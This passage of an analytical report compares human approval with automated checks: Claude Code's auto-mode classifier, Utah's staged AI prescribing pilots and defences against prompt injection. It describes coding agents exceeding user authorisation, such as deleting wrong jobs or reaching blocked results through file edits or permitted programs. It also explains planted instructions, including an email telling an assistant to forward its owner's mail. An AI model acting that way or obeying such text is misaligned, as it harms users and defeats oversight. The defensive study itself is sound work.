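A much larger trial began recruiting in Britain in November 2026. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* describes a plan to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years, and to test whether one specialist with AI can read most images that now need two. At Swedish rates, a trial of that size with two equal groups would record more than six times as many interval cancers as MASAI. It would usually detect a true reduction of 12% in interval cancers,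 but might not be large enough to determine the effect on large interval cancers.

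## Human approval and automatic checks for coding agents

A coding agent is an AI model that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. It can install packages, delete files, change a database or publish code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers used such agents and a smaller survey from April 2026 in which 59% did. The usual safety measure is a permission prompt, where the agent shows a command before running it and waits for the developer to approve or reject it.

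Evidence on whether software can take over a check that people used to do is weaker for coding agents than for mammograms. MASAI counted cancers among randomly assigned women. Studies of coding agents mostly plant or stage dangerous commands and count how many a check stops, which measures the chance that a failure gets through but not the damage that follows. Most of the figures also come from Anthropic, which makes and sells Claude Code, the agent these studies examine most closely.

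### From permission prompts to a classifier

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent must ask the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, allows or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, and recent versions start interactive sessions in it, according to Anthropic's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*.

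Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes three tiers of actions. The first tier runs without a check and covers actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, and narrow types of command that the user has approved in advance. The second tier, edits to files inside the project folder, also runs without a check, because developers can usually review and reverse these edits with version control, which stores earlier states of the code. A classifier checks everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the project folder.

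The automatic check has two stages. A fast filter answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter would block an action, the model reviews it again, reasoning step by step before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. In one such incident, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

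The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and let 6.6% of overeager ones through. Adding the second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but increased the share of overeager actions let through to 17%.

The false alarm rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%. The miss rate is much less precise because it is based on only 52 actions, about nine of which were missed. Its 95% interval is 9% to 30% by Wilson's method, a standard one for small samples. The 52 actions may also be easier than average to recognise, because Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had rejected the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, which leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

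In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected that the action was dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a request to clean up a pull request (a proposed code change) does not authorise the agent to overwrite shared history. The classifier has to infer consent from only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier towards a bad decision.

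When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode returns control to the person. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and that it should not replace careful review of high-stakes infrastructure.

### How carefully people review

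Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to the March post, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August. Most of the actions are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, but the settings they choose also suggest carelessness. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had pre-approved types of command broad enough to let almost anything run, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, so they do object when asked about the work as a whole.

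Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others. The sample came from LinkedIn posts, referrals and a paid survey platform, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

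The most common explanation is approval fatigue, in which people who see many harmless prompts stop reading them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. Each needless prompt uses up some of it, so a guard that asks about more actions can stop fewer dangerous ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, identifies pressure to deliver as another cause and warns against interpreting repeated approval as trust.

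Prompts can also be hard to judge, even for an attentive user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorises whatever code the script contains.

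In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment that directly measured the human catch rate. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without ever running the command. The testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

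Early in a session, testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they rejected about 5%, while the classifier's rate did not change with session length. The decline among testers is consistent with approval fatigue. However, the testers who reached that point may have been the ones who clicked fastest, and Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

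The 13.6% figure may differ from the catch rate in ordinary work. The testers had no code of their own to protect, which probably made them less careful than a developer at work, though knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. The commands were also "clearly" dangerous, while many dangerous commands in ordinary work are harder to recognize.

People can do much better under other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as adding $12 of travel insurance to a booking. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. Their task was easier than a developer's because there were only 18 prompts, all in plain language,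 and more than a third deserved a refusal.

In another group of 44 people, a model first sorted the actions and passed ten to participants for a decision, including all seven that overreached. Participants still blocked only 53.9% of the overreach. The difference from 59.6% could easily be chance, but there is no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful. Even a perfect detector stops only about half the harm if it just triggers a question that people answer correctly about half the time. Auto mode avoids most of this problem because the classifier's blocks normally take effect without human confirmation.

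### Whether two checks catch different things

The two checks can be combined by having a person review whatever the classifier allows. Estimates of the benefit often multiply the miss rates. *Mitigation Effectiveness*, a page from an online framework for delegating work to AI, assumes that human review catches 85% of problems, a second AI model 70% and an output filter 60%. Multiplying the miss rates, 0.15 × 0.30 × 0.40, leaves 1.8% of the risk. The page includes a correction for real safeguards' tendency to fail together, but the user has to supply the correlation.

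Anthropic's experiment makes it possible to test the multiplication, because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic published both totals, along with the 800 commands that only the classifier stopped and the six that only the tester stopped. The other entries follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
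| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The two checks together stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. A person who reviewed every prompt would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

If the misses were independent, testers would have rejected 13.6% of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 16. They rejected six, or 5%. Both checks therefore missed 110 commands, compared with the 100 that independence predicts (86.4% × 11.0% = 9.5% of all commands). Chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments, provided that the 1,053 cases are separate pieces of evidence. They may not be, since Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, and the classifier repeatedly missed the same one, the 116 misses provide less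 evidence than misses on 116 different commands would.

For miss rates m₁ and m₂, the Fréchet bounds from the invoice example are

max(0, m₁ + m₂ − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(m₁, m₂)

The testers' miss rate (m₁ = 0.864) and the classifier's (m₂ = 0.110) sum to less than 1, so the share missed by both could range from zero to 11.0%. It would be zero if the testers' 143 rejections had included all 116 of the classifier's misses. The actual share was 10.4%, close to the upper bound. The classifier's catch rate alone, 89.0%, is a better estimate of the actual combined catch rate of 89.6% than the 90.5% obtained by assuming the two checks are independent.

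One likely reason is that some commands don't look dangerous to anyone who reads only their text, though the published counts cannot confirm this.

In this experiment, multiplying miss rates as if the checks were independent causes an error of only one percentage point, because the reviewer catches so little. The assumed 85% catch rate causes a much larger error. Replacing it with 13.6% in the framework's example raises the remaining risk from 1.8% to about 10%, even if every check is independent. Dependence matters more when the reviewer catches more. In the invoice example, it could raise the share that both checks miss from 2% to 10%.

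### Harm in real sessions

A higher catch rate in a staged test does not necessarily mean less harm in real work. Anthropic therefore also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, only from accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model scored each session from 0 to 10 for how severe any harm was. A 0 meant a fully reversible change, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 meant irreversible harm to the whole company. A second score measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

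Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested, so the benefit does not seem limited to trivial mistakes.

These sessions involved real work and real damage, unlike the experiment with testers. But users chose which mode to work in, and Anthropic advised them to review high-stakes changes by hand. If users followed this advice, the manual sessions involved more live systems and would contain more serious harm even if both checks were equally good. Users of the two modes may also differ in experience.

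The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have the higher rate of serious harm per session, even though a smaller share of its flagged sessions involved serious harm. Anthropic gives neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions, so nobody outside the company can check this or calculate a confidence interval. Session length probably biases the comparison against auto mode, because auto mode sessions tend to be longer and give more opportunities for harm. The comparison would have been much stronger if Anthropic had first changed the default for randomly chosen accounts.

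Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, responded to the August announcement a day later in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). He agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it still lets through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation, especially of Anthropic's results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

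### Ambiguous instructions

Ji, Li and colleagues had already published the first independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, in April 2026. They built a benchmark called AmPermBench from 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs and restarting services. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open which items it covered or how risky the action was. The requests varied in how specific the wording was, how many items the action could affect and whether the setting was low-risk or high-risk. The team compared auto mode's decision on each of 253 actions with the correct answer.

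Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). This is partly because 36.8% of all the actions were edits to files in the project folder, which the classifier never examines. When the expected command-line tool was unavailable, the agent often edited the files that recorded the system's state instead, which had the same effect.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, reports that auto mode caught 27 unauthorised actions and missed 115. The classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it examined, which implies that 64 of the misses were actions it allowed and 51 were unchecked file edits. If the classifier had examined every file edit with the same miss rate, the misses would have fallen only from 115 to about 100. The classifier was not lenient either, since it blocked 31.9% of the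 authorised actions it examined.

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between 81% and Anthropic's 17% to the kind of work tested. That seems right, because AmPermBench places permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, so almost every decision depends on what the user consented to. The classifier misjudged this in most of the misses Anthropic examined. A company's rate will depend on how often its developers give vague instructions. The benchmark has no results for human reviewers, who might find the same requests just as confusing.

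According to Machine Heart, the classifier missed 94.4% of actions on a single item and 77.6% of those with the widest reach. It was therefore better at catching bulk operations, which could cause large losses, but it still missed most of them.

These results apply to the spring version of auto mode, with an older Claude model as the agent. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. After a two-week exercise with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. But artificial attacks are a different problem from vague requests, and Anthropic still lists file operations in the working folder as allowed by default.

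### Showing the approver what a command does

Human reviewers and text-based classifiers can both miss a command's effects because its text may not reveal them. For example, "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but a file in the project determines what it deletes, and in a badly written project it could delete the source code.

In *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues proposed a remedy called Caper. The system saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command there with the network disconnected, and records which files the command changes, which protected data it reads and which connections it attempts. A separate AI model then reads a short report of these effects and decides whether they fit the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if they do; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

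The team used two sets of tests, SABER and YoloFS-Ext. SABER has 682 tasks in which an agent will leak, damage or expose something if it carries out a development request without enough care. YoloFS-Ext has 102 dangerous tasks in which the harm is hidden inside a tool that the user asks the agent to run. Each dangerous task is paired with a safe one that has the same request and command but a harmless tool, so any block in the safe task is a false alarm.

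| | SABER tasks ending in harm | Hidden-harm tasks ending in harm | Safe twins with a false block |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in its own test setup | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code, because both used the same agent and the same approving model. That model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the auto mode figures do not measure the product Anthropic's customers receive. But even a better model could not tell a dangerous tool from its safe counterpart by the command alone, because the two commands are identical.

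In further tests on the hidden-harm tasks, the same approving model worked without the report of effects. It let harm through in 17.6% of dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When the model had to predict the effects from the command and the files the command referred to, harm fell to 3.9%, but it blocked just as many twins. With the report of observed effects, it blocked only 1.0% of the twins and let harm through in 7.8% of dangerous tasks. Observing the effects therefore mainly helps by letting the check be strict without blocking most harmless work, which matters because many developers switch off checks that interrupt them too often. The report raised the cost per task only from 1.7 to 1.9 cents.

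Restoring a snapshot cannot recall data that has already left the computer, so Caper needs the network to be off or simulated during the trial run, but many real tasks depend on network access. A malicious tool could also detect the trial run and wait until later to misbehave. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts in this way. Wu and colleagues tested only an AI approver, so they did not establish whether people would also decide better with such a report. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends a simpler step for human reviewers, a prompt that states whether the action can be undone and how.

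### More actions under auto mode

These rates are all per dangerous action or session, so a company's total risk also depends on how many actions its agents take. If they take N actions a year, a share q of these are dangerous, and the check misses a share m of the dangerous ones, then the expected number of dangerous actions that go ahead each year is N × q × m. Auto mode changes m, and it also raises N because the agent no longer waits for human approval. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, and that their tasks run longer without interruption.

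The 25% figure is uncertain because people who adopt auto mode may be more productive anyway, and pull requests are not the same as actions. Suppose the number of actions rises by 25% and q stays the same. On the commands from the tester experiment, the miss rate falls from 86.4% to 11.0%, so harm per action falls by 87% and total harm by 84%. If the flagged sessions are taken at face value, serious harm falls by 62% for the same amount of work, but total serious harm falls by only 52%.

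For ambiguous requests, the harm from additional actions could outweigh the benefit of auto mode. If people also missed 86.4% of unauthorised actions on these requests, auto mode's 81% miss rate would reduce harm per action by 6%, but 25% more actions would turn that into a 17% increase in total harm. This calculation combines two different experiments, so it is not a forecast, but it shows that additional actions barely matter when the new check is much better than the old one and can cancel the whole benefit when it is only slightly better.

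Dangerous attempts may also grow faster than the amount of work, because agents look for another route after a refusal. If the classifier had an 11% miss rate and its decisions were independent, an agent that made three equally dangerous attempts would get at least one past it 30% of the time before the three-block limit returned control to a person. In practice the chance should be lower, because the agent has instructions to find a safer path and the classifier will probably judge similar commands in similar ways.

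The severity of failures can increase as well. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post from May 2026, explains that the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but wider access has increased the damage one failure could do. Permissions and backups can limit that damage, whereas auto mode only reduces how often failures occur.

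If a company's agents attempt ten actions a year that could destroy a production database, between eight and nine would go ahead at the testers' miss rate, and about one at the classifier's. The expected number falls by 87%, but the chance that at least one goes ahead in a given year falls only from nearly 100% to 69%. If the agents do 25% more work, the chance with the classifier is 77%.

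## AI prescribing in Utah with physician review withdrawn in stages

Since October 2026, adults in Utah have been able to get a first acne prescription from an AI without seeing a doctor. They scan their face with an app from Nolla Health, a New York company, and enter their medical history. The software scores the acne, picks one of eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Utah law normally requires a licensed prescriber. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and its licensing division agreed not to enforce that rule against Nolla for a year, provided that physicians check the AI's work.

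The mammogram and coding studies compared results with and without a check, or one check with another. Utah has no comparison group. It starts with physicians reviewing every prescription and withdraws that review in stages as the AI builds a record, so the approach depends heavily on how much can be learned from a few hundred prescriptions.

### The review stages

In the first stage, two Utah physicians must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In the second, the AI sends prescriptions itself and physicians review all of them afterwards, once a week. In the third, physicians review a monthly sample of at least 10%. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* calls this sample weekly, but the state says it is monthly. HealthDay reports that the first stage covers 100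 patients and the second covers the next 400.

Nolla can advance to the next stage only if physicians agree with the AI in at least 95% of cases and the AI misses no "hard stops". A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy or severe acne, that requires the AI to block the request or hand the patient to a physician. If a severe adverse event occurs, the whole service returns to full physician review.

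Utah's earlier pilot, with the company Doctronic, covers only renewals of prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The parties signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025, and the service started in January 2026.

| | Nolla: new acne prescriptions | Doctronic: renewals, as first agreed |
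|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 400 patients | Next 1,000 patients |
| Later monthly sample | At least 10% | 5–10% |
| Agreement needed to advance | 95% | No figure given |
| Permitted medicines | 8, all applied to the skin | About 190, mostly pills |

Physician approval before a prescription is issued keeps bad prescriptions from reaching patients, so it makes harm less frequent. Review a week later can only shorten the harm. That is good enough for a cream that irritates the skin, because the patient can stop using it. A monthly review is less useful for a 30-day supply of pills, because the patient may have finished them by then.

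### Results from the renewal pilot

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that after five months, Doctronic's AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the remaining 9%, they wanted more information first, such as laboratory results. They judged 31% of the AI's referrals overly cautious.

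An agreement rate of 91% would fail Nolla's 95% test. But the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, states that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. If so, a second physician might not meet a 95% pass mark for renewals either.

The severity of the disagreements matters more than their number. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements' risk from none to "minor-to-moderate". Physicians were still approving every renewal at that point, so the absence of incidents can't show how the AI would perform without them.

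The state has since tightened the rule for leaving the first stage. Doctronic now needs 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines, rather than 250 in total. Under the original rule, almost all of the 250 could have been for blood-pressure tablets, and the AI could then have started renewing blood thinners without prior approval.

### What a clean record can show

Even the 95% test is imprecise over 100 cases. Nolla's AI agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. An AI with a true agreement rate of 96% would have a 21% chance of falling below 95% in its first 100 cases, and one with a true rate of 92% would have an 18% chance of passing. Over 500 cases, the weaker AI's chance of passing drops below 1%. The state's FAQ describes a record across "hundreds of cases", which is a better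 basis than the first 100 alone.

For serious failures the hope is to see none at all. If each case fails independently with probability p, the chance of n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This gives 3.0% for 100 cases and 0.6% for 500. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of cases. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reported that in a hospital study of Google's medical chatbot AMIE, supervising clinicians never had to stop a conversation for safety in 98 patient interactions. That is encouraging, but the true rate at which clinicians need to intervene could still be as high as 3%.

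If one acne prescription in 10,000 causes serious harm, the chance of seeing none in 500 prescriptions is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or 95%. Even if the rate were ten times higher, the chance would be 61%. Seeing 500 prescriptions without a serious harm can't rule out a rate of 0.6%, which would mean 60 serious harms in the next 10,000. Nolla would need about 30,000 prescriptions without a serious harm to bring the upper bound down to one in 10,000. The company estimates that only 100,000 people in Utah have active acne at any time.

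The requirement of no missed hard stops has a similar weakness, because only patients who have a hard stop can test it. If ten of the first 100 patients have one and the AI catches all ten, the upper bound on its miss rate is 26%. If 50 of 500 have one and it catches all 50, the bound is still 6%. Testing the system on invented patients is an easier way to get a tight bound. If it caught the reason for refusal in all 300 of 300 such patients, the bound would fall to 1%, provided they resemble real patients. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser mentioned more than 10,000 test cases before the launch, but not how many of them called for a refusal.

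(All these bounds assume that cases arrive as they would in ordinary use, so they don't hold for someone who is trying to trick the system.)

### Common errors and severe harm

Staged review can therefore measure how often common errors occur, such as prescribing a cream that is too strong or doesn't help the patient. If 2% of prescriptions have a fault that physicians can recognise, 500 cases will contain about ten faulty prescriptions, which is enough for a usable estimate of the error rate and for Nolla to learn what goes wrong.

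Protection against severe harm comes mainly from the list of permitted drugs. The most likely side effects of the eight medicines are redness, dryness and peeling, and pharmacies already sell some of these medicines without a prescription. The AI may not prescribe any oral medicine, which rules out isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The expectation that the AI will rarely injure anyone badly rests on pharmacology, and data from 500 patients in the pilot will do little to strengthen it.

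The list limits the harm the medicine itself can do to a patient, but not the harm from a wrong diagnosis, such as when the app treats a more serious condition as acne and the patient puts off seeing a doctor. It also doesn't stop the software from approving a permitted cream for a patient who shouldn't use it.

Doctronic's list gives much weaker protection. It excludes controlled substances, and in 2026 the state removed two more drugs, butalbital and flecainide. Flecainide treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones. However, the original list also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and pills that can push a diabetic's blood sugar dangerously low. The task itself gives some protection, since a clinician chose the drug and the AI can't change the dose. Refusing a renewal can also be unsafe. A patient who runs out of a blood thinner has a higher risk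 of stroke, so an overly cautious AI could do harm if a physician is slow to pick up the case.

### How large a sample the last stage needs

After the first 500 patients, reviewers have to rely on the monthly sample to tell whether the AI is getting worse. Suppose they find errors in 1% of prescriptions, and some change doubles this to 2%. Ten reviews a week would barely show the difference, because the chance of a week without errors would fall only from 90% to 82%.

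A workable rule is to review 900 prescriptions and raise an alarm if at least 15 contain an error. If the rate is still 1%, this gives a false alarm about 4% of the time. If the rate has doubled, it detects the change about 80% of the time. The size of the weekly sample then depends on how soon the state wants to know:

| Time to notice a doubling | Reviews per week | Prescriptions per week, if physicians review 10% |
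|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 225 | 2,250 |
| 12 weeks | 75 | 750 |
| 26 weeks | 35 | 350 |
| 52 weeks | 17 | 170 |

If Nolla issued 100 prescriptions a week, a 10% sample would take 90 weeks to reach 900 reviews, but the pilot lasts only 52. At any volume, 900 reviews at 10% mean 9,000 prescriptions, so a doubling of the error rate would cause about 90 additional errors before the alarm. Reviewing every prescription would reduce that to about nine. Saving physicians' time may justify 90 more cases of irritated skin, but it would not justify 90 more errors with blood thinners. Yet Doctronic's agreement allows a smaller sample than Nolla's. It would make more sense to set the sampled share for each group of drugs according to how much harm an error could do.

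The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they notice only half, the sample has to double to about 1,800. Reviewers also need to record how serious each problem is. If they recorded only whether they agreed with the AI, and normally disagreed 9% of the time, as in the renewal pilot, a doubling of real errors from 1% to 2% would raise disagreement from 9% to 10%. Detecting that rise with the same reliability would take about 5,200 reviews.

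### Errors that reviewers miss

Physicians may miss some of the AI's errors, so a clean record doesn't show that there were none. If they catch half, 500 cases without a detected error give an upper bound of 1.2% on the true error rate, twice the 0.6% that would apply if they caught every error. Nolla's second physician will catch fewer of the errors the first one misses if both work from the same photographs and answers. For example, if a patient doesn't yet know that she is pregnant, her answers will mislead the AI and both physicians. Reviewers' attention may also decline over a long series of good prescriptions, as it appeared to among the software testers.

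Physicians judged whether each renewal was appropriate given the information that the AI had gathered, so their 91% agreement rate is weak evidence of whether the AI missed questions it should have asked. A patient's full health record would help fill those gaps, and in May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to make access to it a condition of the pilot.

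Doctronic may never learn of harm that appears later. It must report bad outcomes it knows about, but a patient who falls ill may go to a hospital and not mention the app. The doctor who wrote the original prescription gets no alert about the renewal, although it appears in a shared database of medication histories, as Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported. Nolla's weekly patient check-ins should pick up side effects and treatments that aren't working, including some that a physician looking at the prescription would not have predicted.

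### New patients and new versions

The bound of 0.6% applies to patients like the first 500. Suppose 25 of them have very dark skin, on which inflamed acne looks different in a photograph. Even if the AI makes no errors with these 25, the upper bound for such patients is 11%. Early users of a paid app may also be younger and healthier than later ones. The state could ask for results by group and keep full review for any group with too few cases, much as it now does for Doctronic's groups of medicines.

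Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that he hopes to treat patients from the age of 13 and that the company is exploring prescribing birth control. The first 500 patients are all adults, so their results provide no direct evidence about children. Birth control would be a bigger change, because some hormonal contraceptives can cause blood clots. Nolla would then be relying on its record on common errors without the short list of mild drugs that made severe harm unlikely.

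Updates raise the same difficulty without visibly changing the service. Doctronic's agreement provides for regular updates to its safety settings and for using clinical outcomes to train the AI. In a commentary summarised by TechTarget, Stanford health policy scholar Michelle Mello warned that vendors may change a tool significantly after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. Treating every new version as having no record would be too strict for small corrections, but the Norwegian mammogram comparison shows that a new version can do better on average and no better on the cases that matter most.

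A company can limit the problem by running each new version on stored cases and having physicians review every case where its decision differs from the old version's. This is quick and catches many common errors before they reach patients. For a substantial update, it would be sensible to also return to weekly review of all prescriptions. Doctronic's agreement requires the state's written approval for changes to the protocol, but it doesn't require an updated model to return to an earlier stage.

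### Access, cost and the physicians' objections

The argument for the pilot is that waiting for a doctor also does harm. Nolla says the average wait for a dermatologist in Utah is 61 days and 11 counties have no dermatologists, according to KDXU. It estimates that only about a tenth of people with active acne ever see one. The app costs about $5 a month, while a typical dermatologist visit costs $150 to $300. Patients pay for medicine in either case. The shortage may also get worse. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reported that an executive at Intermountain Health, one of the state's large hospital groups, expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035.

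These figures are a reason to run a trial, but they don't measure a benefit. Many people with mild acne would otherwise buy a cream at a pharmacy or use an ordinary telehealth service, so the app saves them much less than 61 days. In its status report on the renewal pilot, the state wrote that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of the measurements of benefit for later stages.

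Physicians' objections have been strongest on renewals. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. It argued that a renewal is an occasion to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and look for side effects. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash. The concern is serious because Doctronic's list includes the gout drug allopurinol, and a rash in someone taking it can be the first sign of a rare, life-threatening reaction. The AI does ask about new side effects, but a few hundred renewals would probably not include any patient with this reaction.

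The state refused to suspend the pilot and replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). That reply answers the objection only for the first stage, but the campaign group Public Citizen (2026) objected to the later stages, in which human review becomes occasional.

The same objections matter less for acne creams, where a missed warning sign will rarely be dangerous. But John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, doubts that AI can meet the standard required to practise medicine on its own. Nolla met the licensing board before its pilot began, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Someone outside the company will therefore help decide what counts as an error, and every rate in the pilot depends on that definition.

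## Defences against prompt injection and the limits of attack tests

The error bounds for Utah's prescribing pilot hold only if cases arrive as they do in ordinary use. An attacker breaks that condition by choosing the cases. This happens in prompt injection, where an AI agent follows instructions that an outsider has planted in text it reads, such as an email, a web page, a file or a code comment. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of an email with instructions for an AI assistant to forward all its owner's mail to a third party.

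The attack works because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of the web page as a single stream of text. Developers train models to give the user's words more authority, but nothing in the model enforces that priority. A forged invoice could therefore contain both false bank details and an instruction for the invoice agent to treat them as already approved.

### Detecting an attack or restricting the agent

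Some defences rely on recognising planted instructions. Developers train the model to ignore them, filter incoming text, or mark outside text so that the model treats it as untrusted. These methods are easy to add to an existing agent, but they depend on learned behaviour and guarantee nothing (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). Other defences restrict what the model can do after reading untrusted text, on the assumption that it will sometimes be fooled.

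In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared measures of both kinds by switching them on and off in six coding tools, all running GLM-5.2. They planted attacks in ordinary programming tasks and checked separately whether each attack took effect and whether the agent completed the task.

| Measure | Attack checks that succeeded, off → on | Work checks passed, off → on |
|---|---|---|
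| No network access | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| List of permitted commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Filter for planted instructions | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

Each row used different tasks, so the rows cannot be used to rank the measures. Cutting off the network stopped nearly all the attacks it was tested against, but it also stopped legitimate work that needed the network. That lost work accounted for 161 of the 162 additional failures. Forbidding certain commands increased the work completed, because some attacks had been spoiling the agent's output. Restricting agents to a list of permitted commands stopped only about half the attacks, because agents sometimes carried out a forbidden operation through a permitted program.

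The filter result is weak evidence about detection in general. Only one tool could be compared with and without the filter. Attacks succeeded in 14 of 60 checks with it and 16 of 60 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The filter also looks for explicit patterns, while the planted text in these tasks often resembled routine work instructions.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

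Researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere published the best-known restrictive design, CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), in 2025. Willison welcomed it as an exception to two and a half years of little progress towards a robust solution to prompt injection.

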